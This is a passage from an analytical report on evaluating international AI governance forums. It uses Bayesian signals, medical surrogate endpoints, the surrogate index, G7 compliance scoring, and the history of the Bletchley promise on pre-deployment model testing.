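A signal is informative if it is more common after effective forums than after ineffective ones. Suppose that 20% of forums change practice. Suppose also that 90% of these effective forums produce a declaration, and so do 80% of ineffective ones, because officials usually agree a text before the leaders arrive. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a forum with a declaration is effective:

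P(effective | declaration) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 22%

The declaration has raised the probability that the forum is effective by only two percentage points. The absence of a declaration would be more informative. It would lower the probability to 11%, because 10% of effective forums fail to produce one, compared with 20% of ineffective forums.

A rarer and costlier signal can have a much larger effect. Suppose that within a month of a forum, three companies sign contracts that give outside testers access to their models, with a financial penalty for withdrawing it. If this happens after 30% of effective forums and 5% of ineffective ones, the probability that the forum was effective rises from 20% to 60%:

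P(effective | contracts) = (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 60%

The 5% has to include companies that would have signed the contracts anyway. If those companies raised it to 20%, the probability would be only 27%. An evaluator therefore needs to know the baseline to interpret the signal.

Several weak signals together are also less persuasive than they may seem. If all six signals in the table were independent and as weak as the declaration, seeing all of them would raise the probability from 20% to 34%. But they are not independent, because a president's attendance attracts reporters and encourages other governments to sign. An observer who counts the president, the headlines and the signatures separately is partly counting the same fact three times.

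### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A cancer trial may take many years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure whether it shrinks tumours, using tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets it out as four conditions. The treatment must affect the outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate. The fourth condition is the most demanding: once researchers know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment must not help them predict the outcome. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, this means:

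P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

For a forum, the treatment could be attending a workshop, the surrogate could be hiring an outside auditor within six months, and the outcome could be delaying an unsafe model within three years. The fourth condition holds if, among companies that hired an auditor, those that attended the workshop are exactly as likely to delay an unsafe model as those that did not attend, and the same is true among companies that did not hire one. The condition fails if the workshop also affects delays in another way, such as by introducing a company's head of safety to a regulator whose advice she later follows. It also fails if companies that attended hire less thorough auditors than other companies do, to have something to report.

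Researchers can rarely be sure that a surrogate meets this standard. A guideline for clinical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Testing the fourth condition requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people. Once an evaluator has that data for a forum, they no longer need the surrogate there, though the result could help in judging the next forum.

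#### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse. Doctors once gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Researchers then tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

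A summit can improve an early signal and still worsen the outcome, even when the signal is good for the outcome on average and the summit affects the outcome only through that signal. Imagine 100 AI companies, where the signal is having a written safety policy and the outcome is thorough model testing. Seventy of them test thoroughly whether or not they have a policy, and the other 30 do so only if they have one. Without a summit, only those 30 have policies, so all 100 companies test thoroughly. At the summit, the 70 agree to write policies, but six of the 30 replace theirs with a vague joint declaration and stop testing. The number of companies with policies rises from 30 to 94, while the number that test thoroughly falls from 100 to 94.

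| | Without the summit | With the summit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a policy | 30 | 94 | +64 |
| Companies that test thoroughly | 100 | 94 | −6 |

Policies do help on average, because all 100 companies would test if every company had one and only 70 would if none did. An evaluator who multiplied the rise in policies (64 points) by their average benefit (30 points) would predict that 19 more companies test, but six fewer do. The prediction ignores the difference between the two kinds of company, which affects both who has a policy and who tests. Prentice's criterion would have ruled out policies as a surrogate for testing, because among companies without a policy, all test if there is no summit and none test if there is one.

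*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example for heart drugs. In it, the treatment raises the chance of a good surrogate result by 62 percentage points, and a good surrogate result raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points, but the treatment lowers the chance of a good outcome by five points.

Such reversals may be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms that run thousands of experiments a year. Most participants thought that an early effect seldom changes from good to bad, or the reverse, over the long run. Changes to content quality were one exception. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less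 active after two years. A pledge that leads to quick, shallow testing could similarly look better at first than later.

### The surrogate index

Economists have tried to improve on single surrogates by combining several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose using early measures together to predict the long-run outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment in which researchers know who received the treatment but have only early results. The other consists of records about other people, with both early and long-run results. The method has three steps:

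1. Use the records to estimate how the long-run outcome Y depends on the early measures S and on background characteristics X. The resulting prediction, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

Suppose records of past company behaviour show that hiring an auditor predicts six more days of outside testing per model three years later, and setting up a board committee predicts four more. If a forum raised the share of companies with an auditor by 50 percentage points and the share with a committee by 25 points, its predicted effect would be 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 4 more days of outside testing per model.

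The prediction is correct only under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, after researchers adjust for background characteristics, the treated and untreated groups do not differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Random assignment ensures this on average. *Surrogacy* means that the early measures together meet Prentice's fourth condition, so they capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome. *Comparability* means that a given set of early results predicts the same long-run outcome in the records as in the experiment. In the example, comparability would fail if companies in the records hired auditors because they wanted to find faults, but companies at the forum hired them because a minister was watching.

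#### How well the index has predicted long-run results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The index predicted 6.1 points from the first 18 months of data, using records from three other places in California. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months would last would have given 11.7 points, which is too high because the effect faded. With only the first three months of data, however, the index predicted 1.1 points.

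The paper's own checks give reason for caution. With 18 months of data, the surrogacy assumption passed its test, but the comparability assumption failed. The difference between Riverside and the other places was only about one percentage point, but it was too consistent to be due to chance. Without the surrogacy assumption, the effect could be anywhere from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

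The index did less well in development economics. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied it to nine randomised trials of programmes such as cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy, with results 5 to 20 years after treatment. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the index was typically too low by 0.05 to 0.06, about half the effect. Its standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the real long-run data, so a researcher could have been very confident in an estimate that was much too small.

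Bernard and colleagues suggest that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes worked. The average error was larger for complex programmes than for simple ones (0.093 against 0.016), though with only 16 treatments this could be chance. A forum that works through pledges, friendships and new institutions at once seems to be a complex programme. More accurate predictions in the first step also did not lead to smaller errors in the estimated effect. For example, company size might predict the amount of testing very well without helping to measure what a forum changed.

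Companies have had more success using early signals to predict results over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but always answering "no clear effect" would have matched the 63-day conclusion about 79% of the time. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the predictions, 79% were clear successes at 63 days and none were clearly harmful. The predictions identified only 65% of all clear successes.

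*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes an experiment at another company in which estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

### Why forums lack the data for an index

An index for forums would need records of many earlier forums, covering both their early signals and what companies and governments did years later. The main series of AI summits has had only four meetings, two of them in the past two years. With four summits and the six signals in the table, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the records perfectly, and an evaluator would have no way to choose between them.

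Even large technology companies struggle with this problem. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learning an index purely from experiments takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components, and many companies have too few. Participants also generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments like those used to build it, so one built from changes to notifications could mislead a company changing how it ranks content. Forums differ from each other at least as much as these experiments do. Bletchley was a small summit about severe risks and New Delhi was a large one with much commercial business, so a signature probably did not mean the same thing at both.

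An evaluator could instead use records of individual companies, which are more numerous. But nobody assigns companies to forums at random, and a company that already cares about safety is more likely to hire an auditor early and to test its models thoroughly later. The index would then count some of the effect of the company's attitude as an effect of the auditor. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a different method for when a hidden factor like this affects both the surrogate and the outcome, but that method also requires data that forums do not have.

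It is also hard to isolate the effect of one meeting in a series. Companies that respond well to one summit may be invited to the next, and their later practice will reflect both. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains that when early success leads to further treatment, the index tends to overestimate the effect of a single treatment. An index based on records from the first four AI summits could therefore overestimate the effect of a one-off workshop.

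### Announcements and compliance at G7 summits

Economic summits have a longer history than AI governance forums. Mina Baliamoune (2000) studied the G7 summits from Rambouillet in 1975 to Munich in 1992, asking whether their announcements affected the economy and whether governments met the goals they had set. Baliamoune gave countries partial credit for partly meeting a goal. To look for announcement effects, the study used a vector autoregression, which predicts each economic variable from earlier values of itself and the others. Researchers can use it to check whether the variables moved unusually after a summit.

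Kirchner's *The G20 and global governance* reports that Baliamoune found no evidence that G7 announcements affected a range of economic and financial variables. Compliance was low, and even when governments met their goals, the economy did not necessarily perform better. Kirchner takes the lack of market reaction as a sign that the G7 lacked credibility. Markets might also fail to react because traders already expected the announcement, but low compliance makes Kirchner's explanation more plausible, since traders had little reason to expect governments to do what they announced.

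Even a visible reaction would not have shown that the forum caused it. Kirchner describes a 2009 study in which Marcel Fratzscher examined 76 G7 communiqués and found that exchange rates tended to move afterwards in the direction the ministers wanted. Fratzscher concluded that the G7 had correctly identified misaligned currencies but had not caused the correction.

Kirchner also examined the G20, a larger group of major economies. Countries with better domestic policies and institutions complied more with their summit commitments, but compliance did not predict later improvements in those policies or institutions. Signing a commitment probably predicts no more than complying with it. The comparison with AI forums is imperfect because inflation and growth depend on millions of people, whereas the head of one AI company can order a new test. AI forums also have no equivalent of the daily exchange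 rates that Fratzscher used, since share prices reflect expected profits more than safety.

### What happens when people are rewarded for a signal

A signal that predicts practice well may become less reliable once people make it a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. If a foreign ministry judges its summit by the number of signatures, its officials have reason to raise that number by inviting more countries and removing any sentence that might stop a government from signing.

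The earlier calculation can show how much less informative a signature count becomes once funders reward it. Suppose that, without such rewards, 60% of effective forums and 20% of ineffective ones attract at least 30 signatures. Reaching 30 would then raise the probability that a forum is effective from 20% to 43%. Now suppose that funders start rewarding signatures, and organisers of ineffective forums soften their texts so that 55% of these forums reach 30, while the share of effective forums that do so rises only to 65%. Reaching 30 would then raise the probability from 20% to just 23%, even though more forums would reach the target.

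Signatories can game early signals. A company that earns praise for having a safety framework can publish a thin one, and a company that needs an auditor by a deadline can hire the least demanding firm. Sigerson and colleagues describe an equivalent problem at online platforms, which participants called "metric gaming". A company might find that users who are active after seven days are often still active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60.

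Athey and colleagues suggest that using several surrogates can reduce this problem. For example, a misleading advertisement may attract many clicks, but the people who click will probably not spend long on the website. An evaluator of a forum could likewise check whether a company has hired an auditor, how many days of access the auditor has and whether the company has fixed any fault the auditor found. A company could fake all three, but that may take almost as much effort as doing the work.

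### When it is worth acting early

Waiting for better evidence also has risks. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN's scientific panel warned that, for AI policy in general, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The UN General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the Dialogue should continue, long before anyone can measure most of the effects of its first two sessions.

An early signal is useful to someone facing such a decision if it could change what they do. Suppose that repeating a workshop costs $200,000 and that an effective workshop is worth $500,000 to its funder. The funder should pay if the chance that it is effective exceeds 40%. With the figures used earlier, a declaration raises that chance from 20% to 22%, which is still too low to justify paying. The testing contracts raise it to 60%, so the funder should repeat the workshop after seeing them.

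A faster method can also make up for its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calculated that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to compensate for the successes that the two-week method misses. Cutting experiments from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many, so the faster method would probably produce more improvements overall. Organisers of small workshops might likewise try several formats and drop those after which no participant takes even the first expected step. Organisers of annual summits have far fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

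How much to rely on an early signal also depends on how easily the decision can be reversed. If a company hasn't named anyone to carry out its pledge within a month of a summit, the host can call to ask why, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Closing a testing institute because its first summit attracted few signatures would be much riskier, since its staff would soon find other jobs and the government might need years to rebuild the team.

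## Choosing when to measure

Even an evaluator who ignores early signals and measures outcomes directly has to decide how long to wait. Six months after a forum is too soon to see a law that will take three years to pass. After three years, many other events will have influenced the same companies and governments, and a change that lasted only a year will have disappeared.

### Why one reading is not enough

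Suppose two forums each affect how many days an AI company gives outside testers with a new model. At the first, the company's chief executive makes a public promise. The company adds eight days at once, then gradually drops them as attention fades. At the second, governments agree to set up a testing institute, which has no effect until it has hired staff. Unrelated events also change the number of days by a random amount each month, with a standard deviation of one day. The standard deviation of their total effect after t months is √t days.

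| Months after the forum | Extra days from the promise | Extra days from the institute | Typical change from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 0 | 8 | 4.9 |

An evaluator who measured only after 12 months would find the same effect for both forums, and could easily mistake it for the influence of other events. After six months only the promise would seem to have worked, and after 24 months only the institute. An effect of a given size also becomes harder to detect over time, because the changes from other causes grow. Eight extra days are 3.3 times the typical change from other causes after six months, but only 1.6 times after 24. Waiting makes an effect easier to detect only if the effect grows faster than those other changes.

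Readings at six, 12 and 24 months, as in the plan for the White House accord, would show whether a change was growing or fading. The evaluator should publish all of them, because organisers could otherwise pick the most flattering one. If a forum had no effect, but each of three independent readings had a 10% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

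The period that each reading covers also affects the result. Suppose Fernhill, the invented AI company, releases four models a year. Outsiders test all four in the year after a summit and none in the year after that. A 24-month reading would show that outsiders tested half of Fernhill's models, while a reading of the second year alone would show that testing had stopped.

### Matching the lag to the outcome

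The best lag between a forum and a measurement depends on how long the expected change takes and how soon it might fade. The lags below are rules of thumb, not research findings.

| Outcome | First reading | Later reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published document | At the deadline | A year later | Staff can write a policy in months, but may never update or follow it |
| Budget | After the next annual budget | When that year's accounts appear | Ministers can announce money that departments never spend |
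| New institution | 6 months | 24 months | A government can found a body long before it has staff or results |
| Testing routine | 12 months | 24 months | One tested model may be an exception |
| Law | 24 months | 4–5 years | Legislators need time to consult, draft, debate and vote |

Some of these measurement dates should depend on events. For the Seoul safety frameworks, the natural time for a first measurement was the nine-month deadline. If a government passes its budget a month before a forum, the forum may not affect spending for most of a year. A company that releases one flagship model a year provides only one case after 12 months, which is too few to show a routine.

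The lag between a forum and any law that follows is the least predictable. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that a year after the Bletchley summit the institute still had no statutory footing, although the government had promised legislation. Some time after the Paris summit of February 2025, a source in the governing Labour Party described the planned AI bill as "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. An evaluator who found no law at either date could not conclude that none would follow. Recording how far the bill had got would be more useful, because a later measurement could then show whether it had progressed.

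### How the G7 Research Group takes its readings

The longest-running example of measuring at fixed times is the work of the G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto. It has reported every year since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit commitments, and since 2002 it has published two reports on each summit. The interim report covers roughly the first six months, until the G7's presidency passes to another country on 1 January. The final report covers the whole period until shortly before the next summit.

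This timetable suits the G7 because its leaders meet every year. But the gaps between AI summits have grown, from under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to a planned 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva. An evaluator who always measured just before the next summit would give New Delhi more than twice as long as Bletchley to show results. Measuring the same number of months after each summit would make the comparison fairer.

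#### Selecting and scoring the commitments

Leaders make too many commitments for volunteers to check them all. They made 148 at the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and the group assessed 20 of them, according to the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets the rules for choosing them. The selection should include important commitments, cover each of the summit's priority themes and roughly reflect how many commitments each summit document contains. Selectors may also consider whether governments could comply within a year and whether reliable information exists. These last two criteria make the work feasible, but they probably favour promises with quick, visible results, so a high average score may be weak evidence that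 governments keep promises that take longer.

Analysts then write scoring guidelines for each commitment and search public sources for what each member has done since the summit. The G7 has eight members for this purpose, because the group scores the European Union as well as the seven countries. Each member receives one of three scores:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
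- −1 for failure to comply, or for action against the commitment

The group converts average scores to percentages with a simple formula:

percentage = (score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A government that has started work on every promise and finished none gets 50%. Analysts give −1 if they search thoroughly and find no evidence either way, so a score can rise between the two reports because a government has published more about its earlier work, even if it has done nothing new.

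When a promise runs for several years, evaluators also need a rule for how much progress to expect each year. If leaders promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, the Global Governance Program tells analysts to expect $20 billion in the first year. But it advises against equal yearly steps for budgets that governments plan to increase. Its example is a $1 billion fund that should double in six years. Equal steps would take it to $1.17 billion after one year, while steady percentage growth would take it to $1.12 billion. A government that spent $1.14 billion would be behind if measured against equal steps and ahead if measured against percentage growth, so an evaluator needs to choose between them before seeing the figures.

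#### The 2025 summit after six months and a year

Average compliance with the 20 Kananaskis commitments was 75% by 28 December 2025. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) reports that it had reached 80% by 1 June 2026.

Two of the commitments were about AI, though neither concerned the safety of AI models. In one, leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. Compliance rose from 75% to 88% because France and Germany moved from partial to full compliance. In the other, leaders promised to adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains. Compliance rose from 81% to 88% because France's score rose.

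The two belong to a set of six commitments on the digital economy, whose average rose from 83% to 91%. That is somewhat lower than in the two previous years. Scott, a legal adviser to the group, puts compliance with digital commitments at 97% for the 2023 summit and 94% for 2024. All the commitments together show a larger fall:

| Summit | Interim | Final | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
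| Cornwall, 2021 | 85% | 90% | 5 |
| Elmau, 2022 | 85% | 90% | 5 |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| Apulia, 2024 | 88% | 92% | 4 |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 75% | 80% | 5 |

Kananaskis scored lowest at both readings, but it is hard to know why. Leaders make different promises each year and the group selects different ones to assess, so the promises it assessed for 2025 may have been harder to keep.

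#### How well interim scores predict final ones

Goheen and van Nieuwstadt wrote in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, published before the 2026 summit, that "final compliance usually exceeds interim levels". Adding five points to a summit's overall interim score would have predicted each of the last five final scores to within a point.

Scores for individual governments are less predictable. With 20 commitments and eight members, each Kananaskis report contains 160 scores. The table compares them.

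| Interim score | Number | Full at the end | Partial at the end | Non-compliant at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 92 | 91 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 15 | 41 | 0 |
| Non-compliant | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Full compliance almost always lasted, partly because the final report counts everything since the summit, so a government that acted early usually keeps its score. The exception was the United States, which fell from full compliance to non-compliance on peace in the Middle East. About a quarter of the partial scores became full, including three of the seven on AI. No government that was failing to comply after six months had fully complied by June.

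The averages for individual commitments also changed unevenly, with twelve rising, seven staying the same and one falling. Compliance on protecting data and communications networks rose by 25 percentage points, so adding five points to the earlier figure would have forecast it poorly. An evaluator of an AI forum could still use six-month results to identify clear successes, then focus most of the remaining effort on the partial cases.

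### Deadlines and ministerial meetings as causes of compliance

With decades of scores, researchers can look for features of promises that governments tend to keep. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) reviewed this work and added an analysis using a database of 425 assessed commitments from 1983 to 2013.

Several earlier studies linked deadlines to higher compliance. In a study of 42 finance and development commitments, a timetable and a prominent place in the summit's text were the features most strongly associated with compliance. Two studies of health commitments found that one-year timetables helped, and the second also found that longer ones hurt. But a study of 39 climate commitments did not identify timetables among the features that mattered.

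The timing of the measurements could explain part of this pattern. After one year, a government with a one-year deadline should have finished, while one with a five-year deadline may look slow even if it is on schedule. Dividing spending pledges into yearly shares reduces this problem, but a promise to pass a law can't be divided that way. Leaders may also set short deadlines for work that is nearly complete. The samples are small, and the Global Governance Program now lists more than 20 features that might affect compliance. If researchers tested 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level, they would expect one to appear important by chance.

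Kirton and Cormier found that meetings of G7 ministers between summits did not raise compliance on their own, and in some versions of the analysis were associated with lower compliance. The meetings did seem to help when the G7 also had a formal accountability mechanism to report on its promises, raising the likelihood of compliance by about two or three percentage points. The estimate for commitments on sustainable development was 25 points, but it was significant only at the looser 10% level, a standard that Kirton and Cormier accept readers may find dubious. They also describe the evidence that summits cause compliance as weak, because researchers have not controlled for other causes or traced individual decisions in detail.

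The most useful lesson for AI forums may be to combine follow-up meetings with public reporting. The G7 evidence gives little reason to expect a meeting between officials and companies six months after a summit to help if nobody publishes what each has done.

### The problem of crediting any relevant action

The group's scores measure whether a government complied with a commitment, not whether the commitment caused it to act. The Global Governance Program tells analysts that they need not establish "strict causality" between a commitment and the action that fulfils it. A government can even comply by chance. Actions before a summit generally do not count, but a government that had already ratified a treaty gets full marks for a promise to ratify it, provided it does not withdraw. Money that a government announced shortly before the summit can also count if most of it is likely to be paid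 out afterwards.

These rules are reasonable for judging whether governments keep their promises, but critics object when people treat the scores as evidence of a summit's influence. The promise on AI for small businesses was to *sustain* investment, so a government could comply by continuing a programme it already had. Within six months, all eight members had fully complied with a promise to promote investment in quantum technology, but they may well have planned some of that investment before the leaders met.

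The program acknowledges this limit, warning that without *process tracing* (following a decision step by step through the evidence), nobody can assume that a summit fully caused the behaviour it called for. An easier improvement would be to score each government on the same question for the year before the summit, as a baseline.

### The Bletchley promise on testing

Whether a forum appears to have changed behavior can depend heavily on when you measure, as the promise of pre-deployment testing made at Bletchley in November 2023 shows. That promise is also hard to assess because people disagree about what it was.

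#### What the companies had promised

The strongest version came from the British prime minister. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" for governments and companies to test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" Britain already had. The UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) described an agreed plan to test models before and after deployment.

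The published text of the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. They acknowledged that governments have a growing role in ensuring external evaluation of models "developed within their countries", and that tests should take place before and after deployment. No company explicitly promised in the text to give the British institute a model before release. An American company could even cite the phrase about countries to argue that testing was a matter for the US government.

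An evaluator could therefore ask whether companies collaborated with governments on testing, or whether each company let the British institute test its new models before releasing them. The first question fits the published text, and a company could comply with little effort. The second fits Sunak's speech and is what most later critics had in mind.

#### February and April 2024

On 5 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the institute's chair announced that pre-deployment testing had begun. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that nine companies had agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing, and that the institute was now putting that agreement into practice. The report did not name the models being tested.

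Companies were less satisfied. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that they wanted the institute to work faster and to explain how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. Unnamed sources close to the companies stressed that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of a test. A government spokesperson replied that testing was under way and that the government expected companies to act on any risks before launch. At this point an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that testing had started but the two sides had not agreed how it should work.

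The April reading looked much worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had, according to a Politico investigation summarised in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful publicly available language model at the time, without giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Staff at AI companies also worried about leaks of trade secrets and slower releases.

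Three of the four named companies had not kept the promise as Sunak described it in his speech, but it is doubtful that any of them had broken a promise in the published text. In the newsletter's comments, one reader suspected that the informal agreement was only the Bletchley session on testing, which contained no specific commitments. Another thought the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and broken its spirit, since those asked for comment had not denied making one. The Center for AI Safety then revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

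Hogarth's February announcement had referred to tests of models from "leading AI companies", in the plural. That and the April account could both be true if companies other than the four had given access, but outsiders could not check this without a list of models and dates.

#### Late 2024

The first results that the institute published did not settle the matter, because they came from models that were already public. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes those tests, which took place in April 2024. (The institute took its current name in February 2025.)

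Better evidence became available about a year after the summit. Britain and the United States had agreed to collaborate on testing, and their institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. The AI Security Institute announced these evaluations on 19 November and 18 December 2024. Both companies had reportedly given no access by April, but each had now given it for at least one model.

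Officials also said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, Hersey reported. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests took place before release and how many models the companies released in total. If the companies had released 20 models and the institute had tested four of them before release, Sunak's version of the promise would have been 20% fulfilled. The evidence at 12 months therefore shows partial compliance, but it is not enough to calculate a reliable percentage.

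#### August 2025

In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the company had released the model to the public in March without a model card, a document about how developers built and tested it, and had published a six-page card three weeks later. The lawmakers complained that the card lacked detail on external evaluations and that Google had refused to confirm whether the British institute had taken part.

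Their letter was based on the Seoul commitments, not on Bletchley, and was mainly about publication. It is weak evidence that Google had refused access. Google DeepMind replied that the institute and other outside testers check its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". In the reply as Nolan quotes it, the company did not say when the tests took place or how long they lasted.

It is also unclear which date counts as the release. Google called the March version a "preview", though anyone could use it. A test in April would have come before the final version but after the public had access. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish exact testing dates. An evaluator would need the same definition and dates to judge whether the Bletchley promise was kept. In August 2025, the fairest conclusion was that testing had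 probably become more common, but outsiders could not confirm when it happened.

A month later, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with testing bodies. So companies could be improving on one measure, access for testers, while critics found them getting worse on another.

#### April 2026

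The strongest evidence of access came 29 months after Bletchley. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement.

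Anthropic released Claude 3 without a British test, but later gave the institute access to Mythos, a model that the public could not use. However, Mythos was only one model from one company, and it was unusually dangerous. The institute still had no regulatory power, and its researchers did not receive information about how companies train their best models.

| Reading | Months after summit | Main evidence | Verdict on testing before release |
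|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3 | Institute reports that tests have begun; companies ask for clearer terms | Started, with details unsettled |
| April 2024 | 5 | One of four named companies has reportedly given access | Mostly unfulfilled, if Sunak's version was the promise |
| November–December 2024 | 12–13 | Joint tests of an Anthropic and an OpenAI model | Partly fulfilled |
| August 2025 | 22 | Google says the institute tested Gemini 2.5 but gives no dates | Uncertain |
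| April 2026 | 29 | Institute tests Mythos while the public has no access | Fulfilled for this model |

Someone who checked only once would probably have called the promise a failure in April 2024, but could have called it a success in April 2026. The sequence suggests improvement, but the readings are not strictly comparable. Journalists, officials and campaigners chose the dates, often because something newsworthy had happened, and the evidence concerned different companies and models. It would have been better to take a reading every six months, recording how many days the institute had with each flagship model released since the last reading before the public got it.

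#### How much the summit added

Even a perfect record of testing would not show that Bletchley caused the testing. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, more than six months before the summit, with £100 million in funding. The taskforce's main purpose at first was to develop British AI models, according to Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023). By September it had a role in evaluating risks, and the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

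Some companies had also promised access before the summit. In June 2023, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The later readings give named examples of access for the same three companies. There is little public evidence that Bletchley extended testing to companies that had made no promise in June, such as Meta. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so other tests may have gone unreported.

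The summit may still have mattered. Sunak announced it in the same June speech, so the three companies could have made their promise partly because they expected a summit. "Early or priority access" was also a looser promise than testing before release, and the later speech may have given the institute stronger grounds to ask for such testing.

The Bletchley summit's largest contribution may have been helping to create the institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) presents the institute as the next step after the taskforce, and Hogarth credits the summit with the decision to give the taskforce's work a longer-term basis and a larger mission. If the taskforce would otherwise have closed, the summit deserves some of the credit for the Mythos test more than two years later. If the government would have made the taskforce permanent anyway, the summit's contribution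 to the institute was only an occasion to announce it.

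## Scoring whether promises were kept

Nobody could settle the dispute over the Bletchley testing promise because the two sides had never agreed what would count as keeping it. Evaluators can reduce this problem with a *scoring rubric*, a list of questions with rules for answering them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains one for eight promises that AI companies made to the US government. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House created no way to check what they did afterwards.

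### Eight promises, 30 questions

Many of the promises were broad. In one, companies agreed to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues turned each part of a promise into a yes-or-no indicator, using the original wording. The eight promises produced 30 indicators, so assessing all 16 companies required 480 scores.

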